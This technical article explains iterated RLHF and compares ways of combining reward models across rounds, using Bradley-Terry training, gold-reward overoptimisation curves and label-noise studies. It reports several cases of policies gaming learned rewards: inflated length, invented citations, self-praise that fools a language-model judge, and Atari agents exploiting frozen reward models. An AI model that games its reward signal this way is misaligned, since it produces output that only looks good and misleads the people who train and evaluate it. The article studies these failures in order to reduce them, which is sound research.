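# Which reward function to optimise in successive rounds of RLHF: single, averaged and ensemble reward models

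## How RLHF works in rounds, and where the reward function is chosen

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A model that has learned to predict text, and then to imitate demonstrations written by people, may still give unhelpful or unsafe answers, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to convey through one "correct" answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians. RLHF uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to give answers with high scores. The language model in this role is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response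 to a prompt.

Developers often repeat the procedure, each time gathering new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, training another reward model and optimising the policy again. After four rounds they have four reward models and must choose which score to train the policy to increase. They can use the newest model's score, the average of all four, the lowest of the four, or some other combination. The choice matters because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever the score rewards, including behaviour it rewards by mistake.

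### One round, step by step

A round starts from a policy that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). For each prompt, the policy randomly samples two responses so that they differ, and a person marks the better one, which gives a preference label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, sped this up by having about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

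The reward model is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the model takes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B to be

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

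A difference in scores is therefore the log odds of a preference. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all labelled pairs, the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that people will choose A with probability σ(1.5), or about 82% of the time. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. The gradient that adjusts the two scores to fit the label is about 4.5 times larger in the second case than in the first.

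Policy optimisation comes next. Most RLHF work uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO samples a response, obtains its reward and compares that with an estimate of what the policy ordinarily gets on the same prompt. It makes responses that beat the estimate more probable and the others less so, and it clips the ratio between new and old probabilities so that no single update moves the policy far. The reward is the reward model's score less a penalty, in the form that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*:

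R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is a fixed reference, normally the supervised model. The log ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence between the two, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference, in nats. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty both to stop the policy collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep its responses close to those on which the reward model was trained.

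In practice the penalty can be very light. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an early Anthropic assistant with β set to 0.001 and typically saw a KL divergence below 100 nats. The penalty therefore typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward model's score, which on the Bradley-Terry scale is the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of being preferred. They suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether. When the penalty is this weak, the policy's quality depends a good deal on how accurate the score is.

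### Why a reward model goes out of date

The reward model is trained on responses from one policy, and PPO then changes that policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang et al., 2024) gives the example of response length. Responses grow longer during RLHF, so a reward model trained on short answers ends up scoring long ones.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, formalise the problem by comparing two reward models. The first has the lowest possible expected loss on pairs from the starting policy, given unlimited labels. The second has the lowest expected loss on pairs from the policy partway through training. On those later pairs, the first model can do no better than the second and in general does worse. Collecting more labels on pairs from the starting policy does not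 close this gap. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, since a perfect model of them would be the best one for every policy. That seems a safe assumption for a network trained to condense human judgement into one number.

Even if a reward model's errors on new responses averaged out to zero, PPO would make the overscored responses more common. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparison data in half, training reward models on each half, and optimising policies against one set of models while scoring them with the other. The two sets agreed early in training, but later the held-out models gave lower scores. Bai and colleagues did not consider the test conclusive, because models trained on the two halves may share failures. Stiennon and colleagues collected human judgements directly and found that under strong enough optimisation,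 the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference. Continuing to train after real quality starts to fall, while the score still rises, is called overoptimisation.

A new round of labels is meant to fix this. Bai and colleagues thought high scores were unreliable because too few labelled responses fell in that range, and that a policy trained to score highly would supply more. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added those comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model on the mixture. To test the effect of the new data, they also compared two policies trained with the same settings and the same amount of data. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original models. The other learned from a dataset drawn in equal thirds from the original models, best-of-n sampling (generating several responses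 and keeping the highest-scoring one) and policies from earlier RLHF rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and the difference must come from the source of the responses, since dataset size and settings matched. This is good evidence for collecting fresh labels, but it doesn't show how to combine reward models, because each policy had just one.

Meta followed a similar plan for *Llama 2*, collecting labels in weekly batches and training five successive versions of the chat model. Touvron and colleagues (2023) warn that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without data from the latest version. Earlier projects followed the loop less strictly. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that labelling and optimisation can alternate indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from supervised policies. Stiennon and colleagues changed their procedures as labels accumulated instead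 of running distinct rounds.

Human labels are also slow and expensive to collect, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, identifies as a drawback of iterated training in particular. Open-source projects often cannot afford them. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) replaced human labellers with a preference model trained on public datasets. Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels by reweighting the old ones. They weight each labelled pair in proportion to how much more probable its two responses are under the current policy than under the original one, so retraining the reward model gives more weight to the kind of response the current policy produces.

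Fresh labels do not solve the problem permanently either. They cover outputs from the policy as it was when the round began, and the optimisation that follows moves the policy away from those outputs again.

### The loop and its three decisions

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, wrote the procedure out as an algorithm with its open choices marked. In plain pseudocode:

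```
policy[0] = the supervised fine-tuned model

for k = 1, 2, ..., number of rounds:
    pairs     = two responses from policy[k-1] to each prompt
    labels[k] = people's preferences between the two

    data      = combine(labels[1], ..., labels[k])       # decision 1
    rm[k]     = a new reward model trained on data

    reward    = combine(rm[1], ..., rm[k])               # decision 2
    start     = choose from policy[0], ..., policy[k-1]  # decision 3

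    policy[k] = PPO from start, on reward less KL penalty

return the last policy
```

The first decision is which preference data to train on. A developer can use only the newest labels, pool the labels from all rounds so far, or sample from every round while keeping the total constant. Pooling increases the compute needed to train each round's reward model in proportion to the number of rounds. Bai and colleagues pooled their labels. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta started Llama 2 with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout.

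Decision 2 is which reward function to build from the reward models trained so far, and it is the subject here.

Decision 3 is which weights the policy starts each round with. They can be the supervised model's weights, the weights of the previous round's final policy, or an interpolation between the weights of the previous round's starting and final policies.

Decisions 1 and 3 change what decision 2 can achieve. If each reward model is trained only on its own round's labels, combining the models can recover information from earlier rounds that the newest model lacks. With pooled data, the newest model has already been trained on every label used for the older ones, so averaging over rounds gives weight to models trained on less of the same data. Wolf and colleagues therefore treat pooling the data and combining the reward models as two ways to carry information from earlier rounds into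 the reward.

The starting policy affects which reward model has been trained on responses like those the policy first produces. Suppose that in round 4 each reward model has been trained only on its own round's labels. If the policy continues from round 3, its first responses resemble the newest reward model's training data and are very different from the first model's. If the policy restarts from the supervised model, its early responses resemble the round 1 model's training data, and the newest model's training data contains nothing like them. An objective that uses only the newest model might therefore behave quite differently under the two starting points, so the results of testing reward functions under one may not apply to the other.

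Discarding material from earlier rounds can make a model worse at some tasks. Touvron and colleagues report that their third version, fine-tuned only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems, and that bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem. They give no figures, and they used the samples to train the policy, not the reward model, so the parallel with reward models is loose. Still, the result shows why a developer might hesitate to keep only the data and models from the latest round.

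### The options for the reward function

The reward models of rounds 1 to k are r₁ to rₖ. A forward pass is one run of a reward model over a prompt and response. PPO uses a reward for every response it samples.

- Optimising the newest model alone uses rₖ(x, y) as the reward and takes one forward pass per response.
- The mean objective uses the average of the k scores and takes k forward passes.
- The minimum objective, also known as worst-case optimisation, uses the lowest of the k scores and takes k forward passes.
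- The disagreement penalty uses the mean score less a multiple of the variance between the k scores, again at k forward passes.
- Weight averaging averages the parameters of the k reward models to make one model, whose score takes a single forward pass.

The options that combine scores also require all k models in memory during policy optimisation, so an ensemble built across rounds needs more memory with every round. Several reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds can also form an ensemble within a single round, and its memory use stays fixed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used five such models in *Helping or Herding?*, and their disagreement penalty subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance. Weight averaging requires the models to share an architecture, and Wolf and colleagues start every round's reward model from the same checkpoint.

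The options above all try to get a better estimate of one goal from several imperfect models of it. Some systems instead combine reward models to decide which of two goals takes priority. Meta, for example, trained one model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used the safety score whenever a prompt looked risky or that score fell below 0.15.

### The free constant in reward scores

Bradley-Terry training leaves one thing undetermined that is harmless in a single reward model and can be serious in a combination. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Add a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x, and the difference does not change:

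[r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, so two reward models can fit the labels equally well and agree on every comparison even if one scores 3 points higher than the other on questions about cooking and 2 points lower on questions about tax. This is harmless with a single model, because the policy only chooses between responses to the same prompt, and PPO in any case compares each reward with the reward predicted for that prompt. Ouyang et al. and Stiennon et al. shift their reward models' scores so that a set of human-written responses averages zero, but this applies the same shift to every prompt, so the constants can still differ between prompts.

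This invented example shows what happens when reward models' scores are combined. Two models score responses A and B to one prompt, and then the second model's scores both rise by 3, which doesn't change its loss or its ranking. The last column subtracts the variance between the models' scores, with a coefficient of 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Minimum | Mean less variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
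| A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.19 |
| B | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| A, after the shift | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 1.0 | −0.31 |
| B, after the shift | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.85 | 2.2 | 2.43 |

The mean score is 0.1 higher for B both before and after the shift, because the shift changes the mean for A and B by the same amount. The minimum switches from favouring A to favouring B, because after the shift model 1 gives the lower score to both responses, so the worst case is model 1's score for each. The disagreement penalty also switches the preference to B, because the shift leaves the two models' scores far apart on A and fairly close on B. Weight averaging produces a single model, so any constant in its scores cancels when two responses are compared.

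Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median meaningless when models settle on different constants. To fix this, they add to the training loss a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. This pulls the scores for every prompt towards a centre of zero and gives all members of the ensemble a common origin.

That works well when all the members train on the same pairs, as theirs did. Reward models from successive rounds may each have trained only on their own round's pairs, so a score of zero would roughly correspond to the average response of that round's policy. If the policies improve, a later model should give the same response a lower score than an earlier model does, and the minimum would tend to come from the newest model regardless of the response. A cleaner fix would be to choose one fixed reference response per prompt and subtract each model's score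 for it from that model's other scores for the prompt. This cancels the constant exactly, but it requires one extra forward pass per model for each prompt, and any error in scoring the reference response carries over to every other response to that prompt.

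## Gold reward: how the effect of a reward function is measured

Comparing these reward functions requires a measure of quality that training does not optimise. Human ratings could provide one, but an experiment would need an enormous number of them because quality can rise and then fall within a single run. People would have to judge responses from many points in each run, for every reward function, model size and amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human judges with a large reward model, and much of the evidence on combining reward models comes from versions of this set-up.

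### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human labels for InstructGPT as their "gold" model, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back 10% for validation. They used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against one proxy at a time, by PPO or best-of-n, and scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

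The optimisation never uses the gold reward, so a proxy score that climbs while the gold reward falls is direct evidence of overoptimisation. To make scores comparable, each model's scores are shifted so that the starting policy averages zero, and the gold scores are scaled to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the starting average.

The models deliberately differ in size. Ackermann and colleagues explain that a small model imitating a powerful one represents the real problem, in which a large reward model imitates human judgement, which is even more complex.

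The simulation lets experimenters score far more responses than any team of labellers could judge. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring those 12.5 million responses took about 700 GPU hours. A gold model also gives the same response the same score every time, so experimenters can repeat a run with one thing changed.

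### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plot the gold reward against the distance the policy has moved, which they define as d = √KL. For PPO they measure the KL divergence during training. For best-of-n they use a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n·u^(n−1), because any of the n samples can be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses. Log u averages −1/n over these responses, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 12,500, log n is 9.43 and the second term is almost 1, so the divergence is about 8.4 nats.

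The argument assumes that no response appears twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However large n is, best-of-n can at most pick the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. For n = 12,500, the formula gives 8.4 nats. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Long answers usually meet that condition, but one-word answers may not, in which case the horizontal axis of a best-of-n plot overstates how far the policy has moved.

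The gold reward R follows a different curve for each method:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both forms, α sets how quickly gold reward rises and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Their values depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The form still fitted, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to that point.

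The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 and the gold reward there is 1.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.90 | 0.80 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

With these coefficients, picking the best of 22,000 responses does about as well as picking the best of 6. This would not be visible in the proxy score, which in the real experiments keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

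The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at 4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

Larger proxies did better, and for reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every proxy size while β shrank as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

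### What further rounds should fix

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use two types of Goodhart's law to explain their curves and to predict what happens when RLHF is run in rounds.

*Regressional* Goodhart is selection on a noisy score. Suppose a response's proxy score is its gold reward X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed around zero. Choosing responses with high proxy scores favours good responses and also lucky errors. The expected gold reward of a response with proxy score s is

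s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If Var(X) is 1 and Var(Z) is 0.5, a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold reward of 2. The proxy overstates the gain, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold reward. Regressional error of this kind can therefore make the gold curve shallower but can never turn it downward.

*Extremal* Goodhart is the failure of the proxy far from its training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will produce answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the downturn, and therefore of β. They attribute the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score to regressional error.

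Fresh labels cover the region that the policy has moved into, so they should reduce extremal errors. They leave regressional ones alone, because the new reward model is noisy as well. To put a number on this, Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward is k times the reward for one such step:

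R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Covering a total distance d in k rounds instead of one raises the gold reward by βd log k. With the invented values α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, a single round peaks at d = 7.4 with a gold reward of 1.48. Four rounds covering the same total distance reach 3.53.

That is probably too optimistic. A policy that has already improved should have less left to gain, as the larger policy did, and α would then fall from round to round. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to break down once the steps become very short. The two kinds of error are hard to separate, too. In a forum post about the paper, Gao, writing as leogao, agreed with a sceptical reader that only part of regressional Goodhart separates cleanly.

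Fixed coefficients also ignore that pooling data should make later reward models less noisy, which could shrink even the regressional error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the benefit of extra labels using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Growth in proportion to log M fitted the smallest proxies about equally well, but either way the returns diminish quickly. Their theory suggests letting the KL divergence grow only in proportion to log M, because optimising further exploits errors that the data cannot correct.

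This may understate the benefit of new rounds. The theory of Aouad and colleagues requires the pairs to be chosen without knowledge of which responses are good. A new round breaks that condition by design, because it collects labels on responses that the last reward model scored highly. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

Gao and colleagues predict the effect of the number of rounds, with a new reward model in each round. Their prediction doesn't cover whether it is better to optimise the newest model or an average of all of them.

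### When the gold model is wrong

A gold model is a learned model with errors of its own. Gao and colleagues' paper includes the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as a prompt. Best of 10 returned the correct answer, "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Under heavier optimisation, best of 30,000 returned a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which received a higher gold reward of 0.55. Gold scores on individual questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. Wolf and colleagues also compare whole distributions of scores, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy.

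Random errors in the gold model matter less than errors it shares with the proxies. If both overrate confident prose, a policy that learns to write confidently will raise both scores, and the experiment will show an improvement where a person would see reward hacking. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both the gold model and the proxies, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer.

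Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, encountered this problem in creative writing. They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes. It matches the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its labels to train smaller judges, some that reason before giving a verdict and some that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak gold ratings.

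One reading is that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how a reward model will perform under optimisation, which would be a strong argument for measuring gold reward after optimisation. But the gold model also gives only verdicts, and all the models belong to the Qwen3 family, so it may favour the same outputs as the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of outputs, it chose the output from the verdict-only side 42 times, close to the 40 expected by chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the higher gold rating opened with the same line, which a human reader would surely notice after two or three stories.

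Even a gold model that matched its human labels perfectly could reward the wrong responses, because labellers may pick responses that only look right, and the simulation counts their choices as correct by construction. In the forum post, Gao suggests that this mismatch between labels and intent plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective. It can affect any combination of reward models, since every model trained on the same mistaken judgements can learn the same mistake.

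### Equal distance, last step or peak

Suppose that the gold scores can be trusted. There is still a choice of where along the run to compare two methods.

Comparing policies at equal KL divergence works well if they were optimised with the same method, but badly if the methods differ. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of greeting the user, increase KL divergence without affecting quality, while a small, well-aimed change can affect quality a great deal. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

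Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward that any policy could reach at a given KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt with one another, fell well short. They also showed that the limit grows with √KL when rewards are normally distributed, the case Aouad and colleagues analyse, but not in general. In general, then, plotting against √KL is convenient but is not evidence that optimisation proceeds in those units.

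Comparing reward functions at the last training step can give yet another ranking. If two reward functions produced identical curves of gold reward against KL divergence, the one that moves the policy more slowly would have the higher gold reward if training ended after the faster one had passed its peak. Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the KL penalty. The penalised and unpenalised runs lay on the same curve, but the penalised runs stopped earlier along it, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Coste and colleagues mostly compare final scores after 3,000 PPO steps, but they train for 6,000 steps with their largest reward models because the policy moves more slowly with them.

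Peak scores can also mislead. In one of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons, a policy trained with a fine-tuned reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with the same judge before fine-tuning had a lower peak but was rated 542 at that step. Comparing policies by their peaks assumes that the developer knows when to stop training, but real training has no gold model to consult. A whole curve with a stated stopping rule is therefore the safest evidence.

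### Label noise

Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled without error, while people disagree about a quarter of the time or more. Coste and colleagues therefore ran their experiments twice, once with clean labels and once with 25% of them flipped. They combined scores in three ways, using the mean objective, the minimum objective and a disagreement penalty. In best-of-n sampling, none of the three led to overoptimisation with clean labels, but the mean objective did with noisy labels.

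Flipping labels at random imitates human disagreement only crudely, because it spoils obvious comparisons as often as close ones. Aouad and colleagues instead drew each label with the Bradley-Terry probability, so most errors fall on pairs of similar quality. About a third of their labels changed, and gold reward still grew with the amount of data in roughly the same way. Neither kind of noise consistently favours one type of answer, as a labeller who prefers long answers would.

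### Checks from outside the simulation

Stiennon and colleagues found overoptimisation with human judges, so its existence does not depend on gold models. The shape of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also has some independent support. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. The curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

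Researchers also usually use language models in place of people when they test a method outside the simulation. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), GPT-4o compared responses from successive checkpoints, and the win rates were converted into a single rating for each checkpoint. The stated reason for using GPT-4o is that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to give scores during training. GPT-4o is at least a different model from the one that supplied the training signal, but it has its own biases.

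*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a judge can miss reward hacking. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on a language-model judge's score plus a bonus for a planted flaw, such as praising its own answer, and used the score without the bonus as their gold reward. On an instruction-following benchmark with constraints that a program can check, the policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3 and the self-praising policy scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happened to favour the habits this policy had learned.

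Wang and colleagues describe a blinded audit in which five of them assessed whether the planted flaw was visible around the training step when, by their measurements, reward hacking began. The audit can support their dating of the hacking, but it gives no evidence on whether the judge's scores match people's view of quality.

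## Optimising the newest reward model alone

The simplest choice of reward function is the reward model from the current round. In round k, PPO trains the policy to increase the score from rₖ minus the KL penalty, without using r₁ to rₖ₋₁. The compute needed per round stays the same however many rounds there have been, and the free constant in reward scores doesn't change which policy is optimal.

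Discarding the old reward models leaves open what happens to the old labels. Two quite different methods go by the same name:

- A latest-only reward model learns from the labels of round k and nothing else.
- A pooled reward model learns from the labels of rounds 1 to k.

Both methods discard old reward models, but only the latest-only method also discards old information. Wolf and colleagues distinguish the two by listing "take last" as a separate option for the data and for the reward model. Other descriptions are less clear. *RLHF Deciphered*, for instance, describes a reward model "retrained based on this new human feedback", which could mean either method.

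The gap in training data between a latest-only model and a pooled model widens with every round. After four rounds of equal size, the latest-only model has learned from a quarter of the labels. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. If the same threshold applied to a project that collects 1,500 comparisons per round, its latest-only models would never reach it, while its pooled model would pass it in round 2, with 3,000 comparisons.

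### The argument for discarding older models

The argument has three premises:

1. The newest labels cover the responses that the policy now produces.
2. A reward model trained on those labels corrects the exploits that the policy has just found.
3. Older reward models can add only outdated errors.

Suppose an invented citation raises a response's score by 2 points under r₁ and 1 point under r₂, but lowers it by 1 point under r₃, because labellers did not see many invented citations until round 3. Optimising the average of the three scores would still reward each invented citation with 0.67 points, while optimising r₃ alone would penalise it by 1 point.

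The best early evidence for the argument comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. A reward model learned from comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs a program made the comparisons using the game's true reward, so the game score served as a gold reward. Training cycled through letting the agent play, labelling pairs of its newest clips and updating the reward model, with up to 6,800 labels in all.

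Ibarz and colleagues took the final reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward climbed while its game score collapsed. Agents with a changing reward model sometimes had a similar but temporary dip, especially when labels were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. They attribute the difference to annotators being able to mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes common in the agent's play.

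This supports updating the reward model, but not latest-only training. The experiment trained the reward model on a buffer of every label collected, so it tested the pooled method. It also updated the reward model throughout training, whereas a round of RLHF runs PPO to the end against a fixed reward model.

The frozen models had also learned from all the labels of a successful run, but three of them failed when a new agent started from the beginning. The final reward model of a successful run may be reliable only along the path that the first agent took in training. A developer who restarts the policy from the supervised model in every round creates a similar situation, because the fresh policy trains against a fixed reward model whose labels came partly or wholly from other policies.

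### What new labels can correct

A new label can correct an exploit only if the two responses differ in it. Suppose that the reward model is linear, so that r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ lists features of the response and w gives the weight on each. One gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss then changes w in proportion to

[1 − σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))] × [φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)].

If both responses contain an invented citation, or neither does, the entry for invented citations in the second bracket is zero, so the label has no effect on that weight.

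If a share p of the policy's responses contains the exploit, two independent samples differ in it with probability 2p(1 − p). When p is 50%, half of all pairs are informative about the exploit. Raychev and colleagues had a policy that opened 94% of its stories with the same line, so only about 11 pairs in 100 would contain one story with the line and one without. At 99%, it would be 2 in 100. The newest labels can therefore cover the policy's behaviour perfectly and still provide very little information about the exploit. Labelling early, while the exploit is still spreading, avoids this problem, as does comparing the policy's responses with an older policy's.

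Comparisons also get harder as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model, trained on all their data, on held-out comparisons. It matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of pairs from the original models, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from RLHF policies. In *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model matched 80.7% of labels where the labeller had called one response "significantly better", but only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure. In a late round, a latest-only model learns mostly from comparisons between good answers of similar quality, and its training data may contain no labels that mark a really bad answer as bad.

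Preference labels can expose a policy's bad behaviour without teaching it what to do instead. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues had policies that answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply, such as a recommendation to seek therapy. More harmlessness labels of the same kind were unlikely to help, because crowdworkers had been picking the *more* harmful of two responses. Beyond the first turn of a conversation, the reward model therefore learned what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

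### When the next model forgets an exploit

The premise that older models add only outdated errors is weakest when a correction has worked. Suppose that the round 1 policy has learned to invent citations:

1. In round 2, labellers see invented citations and reject them. r₂ penalises them, and the round 2 policy stops producing them.
2. In round 3, no response contains an invented citation, so no pair differs in it. A latest-only r₃ that starts from the original checkpoint receives no correction on this point, and may reward invented citations just as r₁ did.
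3. The round 3 policy rediscovers the exploit, and labellers reject it again in round 4.

The developer discarded r₂, the reward model that contained the correction. Wolf and colleagues raise the possibility that iterated RLHF merely produces a recurring cycle of overoptimisation in different forms, and discarding earlier reward models is one way this could happen. It is not inevitable, because features in a neural network share parameters, so labels that reward accuracy in general might also lead r₃ to penalise invented citations.

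The risk also depends on how r₃ and the policy are initialised. If r₃ starts from the weights of r₂, as in the Atari experiments, the penalty remains unless training on other pairs disturbs it. A policy that continues from round 2 rarely samples an invented citation, so PPO has little to reinforce, but one that restarts from the supervised model invents citations as often as it did at the start of RLHF.

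Pooling the data is the more dependable protection. Suppose each round yields 1,000 pairs, and 200 pairs from round 2 differ in the exploit. In round 5, a pooled model still learns from all 200, a model trained on 1,000 pairs drawn evenly from the five rounds learns from about 40, and a latest-only model learns from none. The 200 pairs are only 4% of the pooled data, but the dilution matters less than that share suggests, because the other 4,800 pairs don't differ in the exploit and so don't directly affect the weight the model gives it. Wolf and colleagues found that pooling beat latest-only training over four rounds.

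The case for discarding the older reward models is much stronger with pooled data, because the training data of r₃ then includes every label that r₂ learned from. Keeping r₂ can still help because its random errors differ from those of r₃, and the two sets of errors may partly cancel if a developer combines the models.

### What developers have done across rounds

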